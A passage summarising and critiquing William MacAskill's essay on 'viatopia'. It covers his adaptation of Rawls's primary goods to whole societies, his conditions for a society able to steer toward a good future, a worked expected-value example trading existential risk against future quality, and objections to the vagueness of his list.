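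MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can still see that a good education will keep options open. He contrasts his approach with utopianism, which starts from a picture of the ideal society. Many of the utopias that past generations were confident in look dystopian today. He also contrasts it with what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, in which people solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees much merit in this, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For instance, it doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

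To describe viatopia, he adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. They might include material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society steer itself:

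- Many different futures remain possible.
- People are able and motivated to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments win out over time in public discussion.
- Decisions help people achieve what they value as fully as possible.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

Low risk is only one item among these, so a society might reasonably accept slightly more risk in exchange for a better future if it survives. If the total existential risk is 1% and a surviving future is worth 50% of the best feasible one on average, the expected value is 49.5%. If the risk is 5% and the average is 60%, the expected value is 57%. The trade would be foolish if the extra risk recurred every century, because catastrophe would eventually become nearly certain.

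Some of the conditions can conflict. Stability makes good institutions harder for a would-be dictator to overthrow, but it also makes their faults harder to fix. Leaving many futures open includes leaving bad ones open. Coordination strong enough to prevent every war might require the kind of world government that threatens diversity. MacAskill calls his list provisional and doesn't say how to weigh the conditions against one another.

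Also, not everyone wants all the proposed primary goods. A religious community that values a simple life might see material abundance and powerful technology as dangers. It could still benefit from living in a society that had them, provided it was free to refuse them, so this objection supports protecting that freedom more than it supports rejecting the list.

"On track" is also vague. If it means a 90% chance of a near-best future, nobody knows how to create a viatopia or recognise one. If it means only a better chance than today's, a society with a 5% chance could qualify. Low existential risk is also hard to measure, but rival governments can agree that they don't want everyone to die. They would find it much harder to agree on how the world should make decisions, and each might suspect that the others' proposals were attempts to gain power.

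MacAskill presented the essay as the first in a series and left the concrete description of viatopia to later essays. The democracy and markets that Goldstein and Salib defend could be one concrete form of viatopia, if they also protected beings who can't vote or own property.
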